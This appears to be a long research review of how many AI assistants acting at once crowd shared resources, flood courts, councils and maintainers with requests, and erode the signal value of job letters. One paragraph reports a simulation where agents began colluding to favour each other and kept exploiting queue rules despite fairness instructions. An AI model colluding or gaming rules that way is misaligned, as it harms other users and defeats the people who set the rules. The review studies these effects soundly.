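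Giving the agents different inputs worked better, at least for some models. The researchers added a random number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Sol completed 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini completed 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25. The shared-number and different-number conditions used the same set of prompts, and the overall proportion of requests to A hardly changed between them. But with different numbers, agents in the same group no longer had identical prompts, so they no longer tended to make the same choice.

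This remedy is not yet dependable. Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna nearly did, while Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. Even when agents use chance well, nine agents choosing independently can expect to finish at most 7.40 jobs, by each choosing A about 74% of the time. With an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A, Sol and Haiku finished 7.46 jobs on average, but whoever wrote the rule had to know the servers' capacities. To finish all eight jobs every time, the agents would need someone to assign them to servers, or a second chance to try. Crowding onto A did no harm when only six jobs were left, or when agents had one more round before the deadline.

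Giving agents different messages can help on the roads as well, because warning a minority can shorten journeys even when warning everyone lengthens them. Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents in a group of 20 the tip and warning and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average journey took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of agents who see the travel times choose the emptier road, compared with about 4% of those who see the warning, so warning three in ten agents splits the group about evenly between the two roads.

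The format of a message can affect whether agents act in unison. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, agents placed around a circle read where the others were and then chose to advance, stay or move back. GPT agents synchronized whenever they read the positions as numerical summaries and never when they read them as histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when the influence between agents was stronger. So a developer cannot tell from the model alone whether its copies will act together.

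### Whether a mix of models helps

If sameness causes the crowding, a town whose residents use different models should have less of it. The most direct test is *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 language models and 301 people had to name a city, a colour, a flower and so on, in 12 categories. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would win if their answer matched another player's, and some would win if it differed.

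With no reason to match or differ, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the aim was to differ, two copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two different models and about 4% for two people. Mixing models therefore removed most of the excess over the human rate. The models' written reasoning often showed that they understood the task and were looking for an obscure answer, but two copies may well pick the same one. If an agent's choice involves no randomness, a second copy with the same instructions will match it every time.

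These figures allow a rough estimate of how often agents would collide in a market with several models. Suppose half of users have one model, three in ten a second and two in ten a third. Two users picked at random would share a model 38% of the time, and if their agents tried to avoid each other, they would collide about 16% of the time. That is better than 27% but still about four times the human rate. The estimate assumes that agents choosing restaurants would behave like models naming cities. It also relies on averages, and individual models varied widely. When told to differ, Gemma 3 27B matched its own copy 93% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 11% of the time. Models that reason before they answer were better at differing. The researchers collected the data in November 2025, so newer models may do better, although the server experiment suggests that some of them still crowd.

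*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. In its simulation, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents run on six small, old models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, which have 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model predicts the next round's demand from recent rounds, and a separate number determines how far its agent follows that prediction or does the opposite. In the more elaborate versions, agents adjust this number as they go and form groups with similar agents.

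Johnson finds that the risk of overload depends on the ratio of capacity to population. When the resource could serve more than about half the agents, the diverse agents that learned from experience hardly ever overloaded it. Below about half, they overloaded it more often than his simplest population did. Johnson attributes the change to group size. Seven agents that could sense one another usually settled into two opposed camps of three, with one agent left over. A camp of three fits within a capacity of four but is enough to overload a capacity of two. The crossover stayed near one half in tests with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars "identical cheap firmware".

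The evidence does not support that advice, because Johnson never ran a population of identical models in the simplest case. He calculated what would happen if seven agents each flipped a biased coin, using the resource with a probability equal to the ratio of capacity to population. The flips are independent, and whoever sets the bias has to know both the capacity and the population. With room for only one agent, this method would overload the resource in about 26% of rounds, while his most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5%. When he added learning to the calculation, the identical models herded together and did worst of all under scarcity. The comparison therefore supports well-chosen randomness over both sameness and diversity, but provides little evidence on whether seven copies of a modern assistant would do better than seven different ones.

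The ratio is still a useful idea. If 300 parties want 100 tables, most won't get one, whatever their assistants do, and a few extra collisions make little difference to how many people eat. Extra collisions may make a large difference on a hospital's wireless channel, where an overload can delay everyone's alerts. Low overload can also mean that capacity is going unused. In Johnson's grouped populations, demand stayed at around three or four agents even when there was room for more.

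In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used larger commercial models on a similar problem, in groups of three or four. With four agents and room for two, the more capable models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the less capable ones in 53.8%, against 31.25% for coin flips. They warn that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how much randomness they added. Personality clearly matters, since in groups of three with room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the resource 25% of the time and agents told to be optimistic 89%. In a town of assistants, users who give different instructions add variety even when they share a model, but users who never change the provider's default all have the same instruction.

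Using different models probably helps agents avoid crowding one another, but the direct evidence comes from pairs of models naming things. A better test would have agents built on several models choose between the same two roads, which Ezaki and colleagues did not do. Variety would not help Pigou's drivers, however. Assistants built on a hundred different models would all send their users down the narrow road, because for each user it is never the slower choice.

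### Holding tables until the last hour

Suppose that on Saturday Ruth's town has 100 restaurant tables and 100 parties who each want one. Cancelling is free until an hour before dinner and people like to keep their options open, so each party's assistant tries to book three tables, planning to release two shortly before the deadline. The first 33 assistants take 99 tables and the next one gets the last table. The other 66 parties find the town fully booked, even though it has enough tables for everyone.

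An hour before dinner, the 33 assistants release 66 tables, one for each party still without a table. If all those parties are still looking, everyone may get to eat out. But if half of them have given up and cooked at home, 33 tables stay empty and the restaurants lose a third of the evening's trade. The 33 users lose nothing, and they could choose among three restaurants until an hour before dinner.

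This is a bad equilibrium of the kind Pigou described. If an assistant held only one table, its user would lose the choice among tables, and other assistants would immediately take the two it left. Restraint by one user therefore does almost nothing for the parties who miss out. Holding several tables also requires no dishonesty as long as the restaurants allow free cancellation, and many users would accept a second and third option if their assistant offered them.

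Correlated choice can then cause problems in the last hour as well. Say that 40 of the 66 released tables are at one large restaurant and 26 are at smaller ones. If the waiting assistants share a model and see the same alert, they may all apply to the large restaurant. It seats 40 parties and turns away 26, while 26 tables elsewhere are free. In the server experiment, this kind of crowding did no harm when the agents had another round to try again. The refused assistants might still get tables if the tables were released at noon, but they have much less time to try again if the tables are released at seven.

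The figures in this example are invented, and none of the experiments above used a real booking system. Perhaps the closest simulation is in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where several agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Two agents sometimes began favouring each other and delaying the rest without being told to. Across the paper's simulations, warnings and instructions to be fair often failed to stop agents from exploiting the rules while they still gained from it. But paying to jump a queue is different from holding a free reservation, and a simulation cannot measure how often assistants hold spare tables now.

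If they do, Mill's exemption for competitors fits this case badly. The 66 parties lost most of their tables to people who wanted the option of eating there but were never going to use it. The public gains very little from letting people compete for tables they will give back.

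## Floods of legitimate requests to public services and inboxes

Ruth's council has to answer every parking challenge it receives, whereas a restaurant can turn people away once its tables are full. Courts, benefit offices and freedom of information officers are in much the same position as the council, because the law gives people a right to a decision and seldom limits how many may ask for one. Many of these services cope partly because a lot of people who could apply never do.

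### How friction rations a service

Friction is the time, effort or money a person has to spend to make a request. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) describe several kinds. People have to find out that a service exists and whether they qualify, fill in forms, collect documents, and then put up with refusals, silence and explaining the case again to each new official. An assistant can take over most of this work, and smaller conveniences have raised demand before. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

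In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the UK's Government Digital Service, describes testing an AI agent. He asked it whether his house's council tax band, which determines his local property tax, was fair compared with his neighbours'. It immediately replied that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested what it could do next. He stopped it there, but he reckons it could have compared floor areas and past sale prices, written a better appeal than he could and submitted it, with the whole process taking one click and costing about 12p.

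Suppose people challenge a £70 parking fine whenever £70 times their chance of success is more than they would pay to avoid the trouble. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid the paperwork needs a 29% chance. Someone who finds official forms hard, and would pay £60 to avoid them, needs 86%. If an assistant cuts the cost to 12p, both will go ahead at anything above about 0.2%. The lower cost therefore brings in people with good cases who could not face the process, but also people with almost no case. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that few individuals calculate like this, but they think the model often describes a whole population well.

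Public services can run short of money as well as staff time. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of entitled people who have claimed in the past. If assistants prompt those who haven't claimed to do so, payments will exceed the budget.

### What one more request costs everyone else

Suppose the council can decide 100 parking challenges a day. If challenges arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through a single queue, the simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(capacity − arrivals), in days. That is 0.05 days with 80 challenges a day and 0.2 days with 95. An increase of less than a fifth makes the average case take four times as long, even though the council can still decide more challenges than it receives. This happens because challenges come in bunches, and a council with little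 spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch.

| Challenges a day | Average time to a decision | Total delay that one more challenge adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.2 days (4 times the requester's own time) |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 0.9 days (9 times) |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 3.8 days (19 times) |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 days (99 times) |

Adding up everyone's time gives the delay to others. At 80 arrivals, one day's challenges take a total of 80 × 0.05 = 4 days. With 81 arrivals every day, they take 81/19, or about 4.26 days. The extra challenge accounts for only 0.05 of the added 0.26 days, and the other 80 people bear the rest. A single extra challenge delays others by exactly the requester's own time multiplied by arrivals/(capacity − arrivals), a factor of 4 at 80 arrivals and 19 at 95. At 95 arrivals, Ruth waits 0.2 days for her own answer and never learns of the 3.8 days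 she adds for the people behind her, which puts her in the same position as the drivers on Pigou's narrow road.

Longer requests can delay decisions as much as extra ones. If the council still gets 80 challenges a day but each takes about 18% longer to decide, its capacity falls to 85 a day and the average time to a decision rises to 0.2 days, the same as if it had received 15 more challenges a day.

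Once arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows every day. At 105 challenges a day, the council would have about 500 waiting after 100 working days. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns that an overwhelmed system may slow down, collapse or find new ways to ration access. The delay itself then discourages some people, but fewer when an assistant follows up for them.

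Real offices can pay overtime or deal with easy cases first, and their delays often last weeks. The multiples in the table are therefore a better guide than the number of days.

### Eighty-four reported surges

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains the service receiving them. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search. A letter drafted with a chatbot therefore counts toward agentic flooding even if a person sends it.

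To find out whether this is happening, they had a language model search the web for services that might be affected, in 12 countries and 13 areas of government. It listed 2,288. Other calls to language models gathered and reviewed the evidence on each, and a person checked each case before accepting or rejecting it. A case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a public body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. That is under 4% of the candidates, but the figure doesn't measure the share of services affected, because the most common reason for exclusion was that nobody had publicly blamed AI.

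Officials named AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In the other 26, only outside sources such as news outlets and professional journals did. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both happening in 42. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites by themselves. They may have missed some, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but can't tell whether an agent ticked the boxes on a short form.

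Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues judge the overall strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax the legal duty to respond. The more serious cases include the German courts, civil claims in the UK and South Korea, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In these services, a successful request is worth money to the person making it or obliges officials to act, and the difficulty of applying had previously kept the number of requests down.

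Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and redesigned part of the service in 13 (15%). Most of these measures were small. Brazil used AI to improve its detection of forged medical certificates, South Korea added a way to check whether a case number was real, and the Netherlands stopped firms from collecting fees on certain valuation objections. Other responses were only advice. In *Using AI to help draft information requests?*, for example, East Sussex County Council asks people to check what the AI has written and keep it short.

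Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments under pressure will turn to fees and other friction because these are the quickest measures to introduce, although they deter poorer and less confident people most. To avoid that, they want governments to identify exposed services in advance, connect them to digital identity systems and establish which measures are lawful. Digital identity would let services limit requests per person, but it would not help with a 4,000-page letter, and complexity is the more common problem in their data.

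The dataset cannot show that AI caused any of these surges. It includes only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI, and it has no comparison group of similar services whose users had no access to AI. Only 25 cases include figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate officials to have made the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI, and an understaffed office may find it easier to blame AI than its budget. The count could also be too low, since some affected services have probably never mentioned AI in public.

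In the UK, evidence of AI use is clearer in the wording and length of requests than in their number. FOIMonkey, in *Generative AI and FOI*, studied requests made through a website whose template ends in "Yours faithfully". By the first half of 2025, "Yours sincerely" was about three times as common as before ChatGPT, and the share of requests that kept to the template had fallen from about 94% to 86%. Yet Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the newspaper that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times that length. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, found a broad upward trend in complaints over three years at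 a dozen bodies that investigate them, but none of these bodies seems to have formally analysed how much of the increase is due to AI.

### People without lawyers in US federal courts

The US federal courts provide better evidence because they record every case. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) studied about 4.6 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, an average of 23,210 a year. In the 2025 fiscal year, 16.8% did, or 41,490 cases. By May 2026, the courts had received another 29,323 such cases that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

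Nearly all the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was greatest in fields such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. It hardly appeared in patent or securities cases, which need long expert work after the first document. One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made the first document easy to write.

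These cases also generate more paperwork. In the spring of 2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer produced an average of 23.3 entries on the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. There were also more such cases, so total entries per court rose by 158%. Entries in lawyers' cases rose too, by 23%.

The share of cases that finish within 180 days has not changed, although a simple queue would have slowed down under this load. The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be working longer hours or spending less time on each document. Court records don't show which of these explanations is correct, and only the last would make the litigants themselves worse off.

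Shah and Levy do not claim that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to it at about the same time. They ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* replies that such detectors are unreliable on types of text they haven't been tested on. The single false alarm among the older complaints partly answers this objection, since those were also legal documents.

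Georgetown Law also points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that have cut back enforcement, leaving people to sue for themselves. Filings by people without lawyers rose during earlier hard times too, by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. But they rose by 52% between 2023 and 2025, so debt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

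*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), by Zhang, Esposito and Yang of the AI company micro1, compares the cases above with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners are a partial comparison group because they presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or by 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The rise is therefore less likely to come from a change in how particular courts treat people without lawyers. Debt remains a possible cause, since it would also affect people outside prison more.

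### Maintainers' and other inboxes

Private recipients can stop accepting requests. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* did so for a while in 2023, when submissions reached five times the usual number. But closing an inbox also shuts out useful messages, as the maintainers of the free data-transfer program curl found.

From 2019, curl paid people who reported security flaws, up to $10,000 for a critical one. A team of seven checked the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, said in early 2026 that the share of reports that identified a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to between one in 20 and one in 30, according to The New Stack's *cURL's Daniel Stenberg AI slop is DDoSing open source*.

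Stenberg tried milder measures first, as the Linux news site LWN reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed some in public, which helped a little. In January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty payments. By then, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

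By May the quality of the reports had recovered. ClawdBytes' *curl maintainer AI security reports are no longer slop* (2026), which is not an especially strong source, says that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed had passed its pre-AI level. Models had improved and payments for reports had ended, so it is hard to say which change raised the quality.

Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. Suppose the team used to receive 100 reports a month, five of them about real flaws. At twice the volume, with one in six genuine, it would have about 33 real flaws to fix and 167 false reports to reject, up from five and 95. Curl's users would be safer, but the team's seven members would be busier than they were during the flood of bad reports. Code contributions create the same difficulty, because someone has to understand a proposed change before accepting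 or refusing it, and a competent change can take longer to judge than an obviously broken one.

Even people who invite messages can receive too many. US government departments often ask companies for information or proposals before buying something. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the Department of Transportation, said that such a request used to bring "maybe 10 responses" and now brings 500, according to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*. If each takes an hour to read, 500 would occupy one person full-time for more than 12 weeks.

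Members of Parliament can't easily ignore email from the people they represent. Hollie Wickens, who has handled constituents' problems for a Labour MP for ten years, told the Guardian that half the emails her office receives involve AI and that they are harder to unpick than before. Her figure is an impression, since nobody can reliably count such emails. Another MP's office has stopped replying to automated campaigns to concentrate on individual constituents, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. This policy favours people who write their own messages, with or without an AI assistant, over those who add their name to a standard letter.

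### Rightful, weak and bad-faith claims

Many of the people behind these surges are entitled to what they ask for. If a service ran smoothly only because they used to give up, that was unjust, and the surge is partly due to people getting what they were already owed. *Los derechos sobrevivían porque nadie los reclamaba*, an opinion piece in Argentina's Perfil, cites an estimate that people in the UK leave up to £24 billion a year in benefits unclaimed. In Argentina, lawsuits over health cover in one federal court rose from 1,130 in 2011 to 5,474 in 2018, before chatbots were available to help. The suits strained the courts, but the insurers were at fault, since nine in ten suits sought treatment or medicine that insurers already had to cover.

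The objection is right about claims that the rules support. Ruth's parking challenge is one if the tree really did hide the sign. Her challenge delays others, but asking her to drop it would put the burden of the council's staff shortage on her, and nobody would then trim the tree. A government that cannot afford all the claims its rules allow can raise the money or narrow the rules, and voters can judge it for either. Relying on people to give up hides that choice from voters. According to Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*, some US federal judges take a similar view and want courts to adapt how they manage cases rather than restrict people without lawyers.

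Tedious forms select partly for confidence with paperwork. They can be defended as a way to help pick out people who need something badly, since those people will take more trouble to get it. That defence would hold if forms were equally burdensome for everyone. In the parking example, however, the person who struggled with forms needed an 86% chance of winning before it was worth applying, while a more confident neighbour with a much poorer case went ahead.

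The objection has less force for weak claims, which are honest but unlikely to succeed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared recent complaints by people without lawyers that showed strong signs of AI text with those that did not. The complaints with strong signs of AI cited more law and came more often from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and these complaints were no more likely to win. The paper also notes that the rise in self-representation does not clearly come from the poorer groups usually discussed in debates about access to justice.

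Shah and Levy find much less change across all cases involving people without lawyers. Among those that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright wins stayed below 1%. The two findings are compatible because Cohen-Sasson's method detects AI's influence in only about 14% of the complaints it covers. AI has probably brought in some weak cases without changing the overall mix much.

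An assistant that serves its user well might warn her that a claim will probably fail. At 12p, she may well tell it to file the claim anyway, and it would be doing its job if it did. The people who lose most are often others with rightful claims. If 80 of the council's 95 daily challenges are sound and 15 are hopeless, the hopeless ones make the sound ones take four times as long to decide. Concern for people entitled to a decision is therefore also a reason to discourage claims with almost no chance of success.

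A bad-faith claim is one that its maker knows is false or submits mainly to cause trouble. Examples include the forged medical certificates in Brazil and the flaws people invented to collect curl's payments. Mill never protected fraud, so these cases would have been easy for him to judge. Schmitz and colleagues found some bad faith and a few organised campaigns, but in most of their cases ordinary people were acting honestly.

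An official often cannot tell these kinds of claim apart by reading them. The UK's information regulator treats a request drafted by AI as valid, but according to Media Drum World it lets authorities refuse some, such as repeated and nearly identical ones. Authorities can use that rule more easily against a campaign than against a single letter that cites a nonexistent court ruling. The writer may have made up the ruling, or may have a sound complaint but a false citation generated by a chatbot. The official has to look for the ruling in either case.

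## Arms races and the loss of useful signals

Drivers who challenge parking fines delay one another, but one driver's success does not weaken the next driver's case. When Ruth applies for forty jobs, however, an employer with one post to fill compares her letter with all the others. If her assistant improves her letter, the other applicants' chances fall. If their assistants then improve their letters by the same amount, her chances return to what they were, and the employer may have more to read.

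### Scarce rank and scarce capacity

The economist Fred Hirsch called this positional competition in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) retells his example of a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everyone is on tiptoe and nobody has a better view.

*Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes Hirsch's definition of a positional good or job as one that is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or "subject to congestion or crowding through more extensive use". The two kinds of scarcity need different remedies. A restaurant can relieve congestion by adding tables, and diners can relieve it by coming on different evenings. Neither remedy works when the scarce thing is rank, because only one applicant can be the best of fifty, however many people the employer pays to read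 letters.

Many contests involve both kinds. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models research assistants competing for places on doctoral programmes. It calls their arms race a congestion externality because each candidate's chance falls as the number of strong applications rises. Hiring more people to read applications would clear the backlog without improving anyone's chance of a place. Adding places would improve their chances, but candidates would still compete on rank for any fixed number of places.

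People care more about rank in some things than in others. In a thought experiment that Frank (2005) describes in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on housing and take too little leisure, much as two rival countries arm at the expense of their citizens' consumption without either becoming safer. If rank mattered equally in everything, there would be no arms race, because a country that got ahead in weapons would lose just as much by falling behind in consumption.

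People in such a race may want a rule that they would not follow alone. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), asked why hockey players skated without helmets but voted in secret ballots for a rule requiring them. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), he answered that a bareheaded player may see and hear slightly better, which helps his team. Once opponents take their helmets off too, the advantage disappears and everyone is at greater risk. So Ruth's forty letters do not show that she likes living in a town where everyone sends that many.

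Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, applies Mill's harm principle to these races. His example is job candidates who buy expensive suits for interviews, making their rivals look worse until the rivals buy them too. He argues that many such losses count as harm because they are large and tangible and fall on people who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a tax on consumption, modelled on charges for pollution. Mill would probably have resisted part of this, since he thought disappointed competitors had no claim to protection. But the suits resemble Mill's own example of factory workers' hours, where the competitors themselves would welcome a limit.

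Kashdan and Klein object that Frank relies on shaky assumptions, including that people will not deal with the problem voluntarily. The objection is fair for job applications. An employer who finds that letters have become useless can stop asking for them, and no law is necessary.

### A contest for a prize of £100

The hundred job seekers in the earlier example stopped at a hundred applications each only because the job site had a limit. Without one, people stop when another application isn't worth the time and trouble. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose ten people compete for a prize worth £100 to each. They can enter as often as they like, each entry takes £1 worth of time and trouble, and a person's chance of winning equals their share of all the entries.

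If Ruth makes *x* entries and the others make *Y* in total, her average gain is 100*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x* pounds. One more entry adds as much to her average winnings as the £1 it costs when 100*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Since the ten people are identical, *Y* = 9*x* in equilibrium, which gives *x* = 9. Each person spends £9 for a one-in-ten chance of £100 and comes out £1 ahead on average. If Ruth made eight or ten entries while the others still made nine each, she would be about 99p ahead.

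Together they spend £90 to decide who gets £100. If each of them entered once, they would have the same chances for a total of £10. But none of them would have a reason to stop at one, just as none of the job seekers had a reason to stop at ten.

Now suppose that an assistant cuts the cost of an entry from £1 to 10p.

| Who has an assistant | Total entries | Ruth's chance and spending | Each other person's chance and spending |
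|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 10%, £9 | 10%, £9 |
| Only Ruth | about 99 | 90%, £8.91 | 1.1%, £1.09 |
| Everyone | 900 | 10%, £9 | 10%, £9 |

Ruth gains a lot while she is the only one with an assistant, and the others can regain their chances only by getting their own. Once they all have one, they spend as much and have the same chances as before, but whoever reads the entries has ten times as many to read. At a minute each, that takes 15 hours instead of an hour and a half.

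Spending returns to exactly £9 each because the contestants are identical and each entry costs the same as the last. People who write their own letters get tired, so each further entry costs them more. If that cost rises in proportion to the number already made, the ten contestants stop sooner and spend only £4.50 each. Using an assistant removes the fatigue, so it can double what they spend even though it makes each entry cheaper.

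In this model, a lower cost of taking part attracts more people, but cheaper entries don't. Suppose it costs £1 to find the contest and register. With ten people, the average gain from competing is £1, so an eleventh would stay away. If assistants cut the cost of registering to 25p, the number taking part can rise to 20, and together they spend £95 on entries. A cap on entries reduces spending. If the organiser accepts only nine entries from each person, ten people with assistants spend 90p each and the reader still has only 90 entries. In practice, people may also run out of suitable jobs or lose interest before spending as much as they used to.

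The same pressure can apply after someone gets the job. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary theory paper, models workers whose growing use of AI raises the output everyone else must match.

### How a costly letter informs an employer

The contest model assumes that effort is useless to the reader of the entries, but an employer may learn something about an applicant from a letter. The letter can serve as a signal, which is something hard to produce or fake that lets others judge a quality they cannot see. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how signalling can work in hiring even if the effort produces nothing else of value. A signal has to be harder to produce for people who lack the quality than for people who have it.

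Suppose an employer wants careful workers but cannot tell which applicants are careful. Being thought careful is worth £10 to an applicant in better prospects. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes £5 worth of a careful person's time and £15 worth of a careless person's, because the careless person has to keep rereading the job description. Only careful people find the letter worth writing, so the employer can rely on it as a sign of care. From a standard letter, she learns only that the applicant did not think a tailored one was worth the effort.

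If assistants cut both costs to a tenth, a tailored letter costs careful applicants 50p and careless ones £1.50. Everyone sends one, and the employer can no longer tell the applicants apart. She could restore the signal by asking for ten times as much material, which would bring the costs back to £5 and £15, but she would then have ten times as much to read. If assistants instead cut the cost to 10p for everyone, asking for more material would not help, because it would cost careless applicants no more than careful ones.

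### Two studies of Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs such as building a website, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave workers on some paid plans a button that writes a proposal tailored to the job. Employers cannot see who used it. Two groups of economists have studied how the value of proposals changed.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals, mainly for evidence that the worker had read the job post and understood the task. They also measured the time between a worker opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. When a worker took longer, the proposal was usually better tailored, and time spent also predicted whether a hired worker would complete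 the job successfully.

Employers seem to have valued this information. Before ChatGPT, a grade one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average proposal and a clearly good one) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, on prices that ranged from $30 to $250. From late March 2024, each extra point on the grade counted only about a third as much as before. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer had lower grades on average.

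Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data from before ChatGPT, then removed written signals from it to isolate the effect of losing them. Employers in the simulation saw only each worker's price, reputation and country. In this model, ability is a quality that employers value and that makes tailored proposals easier to write.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) measured the effects of the button itself, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. It measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Workers who gained access to the button sent better-tailored letters, and the improvement was greatest among those who had tailored their letters least. This resembles the case in which assistants even out the effort needed to send the signal.

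| | Simulation without written signals | Measured after the button arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a tailored letter | None | Link with callbacks fell by 52% |
| Whom employers chose | Top fifth by ability 19% less often, bottom fifth 14% more often | Link between reputation and callbacks rose by 22% |
| Share of jobs filled | Down 1.5% | No measurable change |
| Average pay for a job | Down 5% | No measurable change |
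| Total gain to workers and employers | Down 1% | Not measured |

A callback here is a private message from an employer to an applicant. The link between tailoring letters and getting job offers fell to about zero. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailored letters more than newer employers did, perhaps because they had seen what letters used to look like.

The clearest evidence of harm to third parties comes from workers who did not use the button. For their letters, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters generated with the button. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but anyone who still wrote her own letter gained less from tailoring it because of what other applicants were doing. Access to the button may have raised a worker's own callbacks by about 5%, although Cui and colleagues treat that estimate as suggestive.

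In the simulation, able workers who needed a high price to make a job worthwhile lost the most. Employers hired them 24% less often because these workers could no longer show why they were worth the money. Workers as a group lost 4%, even after counting the writing time they saved. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation too, employers fill nearly as many jobs as before, but they mainly change which workers they choose. Cui and colleagues counted interviews, hires and completed jobs but had no direct measure of workers' ability, so they could not have detected this change from their totals. Their data also covered only about the first five months after the button arrived, when letters had lost only part of their value.

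Employers in the real market could also turn to reputation, but it may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer who relies on reviews can still fill the job, but she knows less about how her hire compares with the other applicants.

The simulation predicts a 5% fall in pay, but Cui and colleagues saw none. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert cover, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, but many other things changed between 2021 and 2024. The share of jobs that workers completed barely changed in their data, which is some evidence that the quality of hires did not collapse. But completion is a crude measure, and AI may have helped weaker workers finish jobs they would once have failed.

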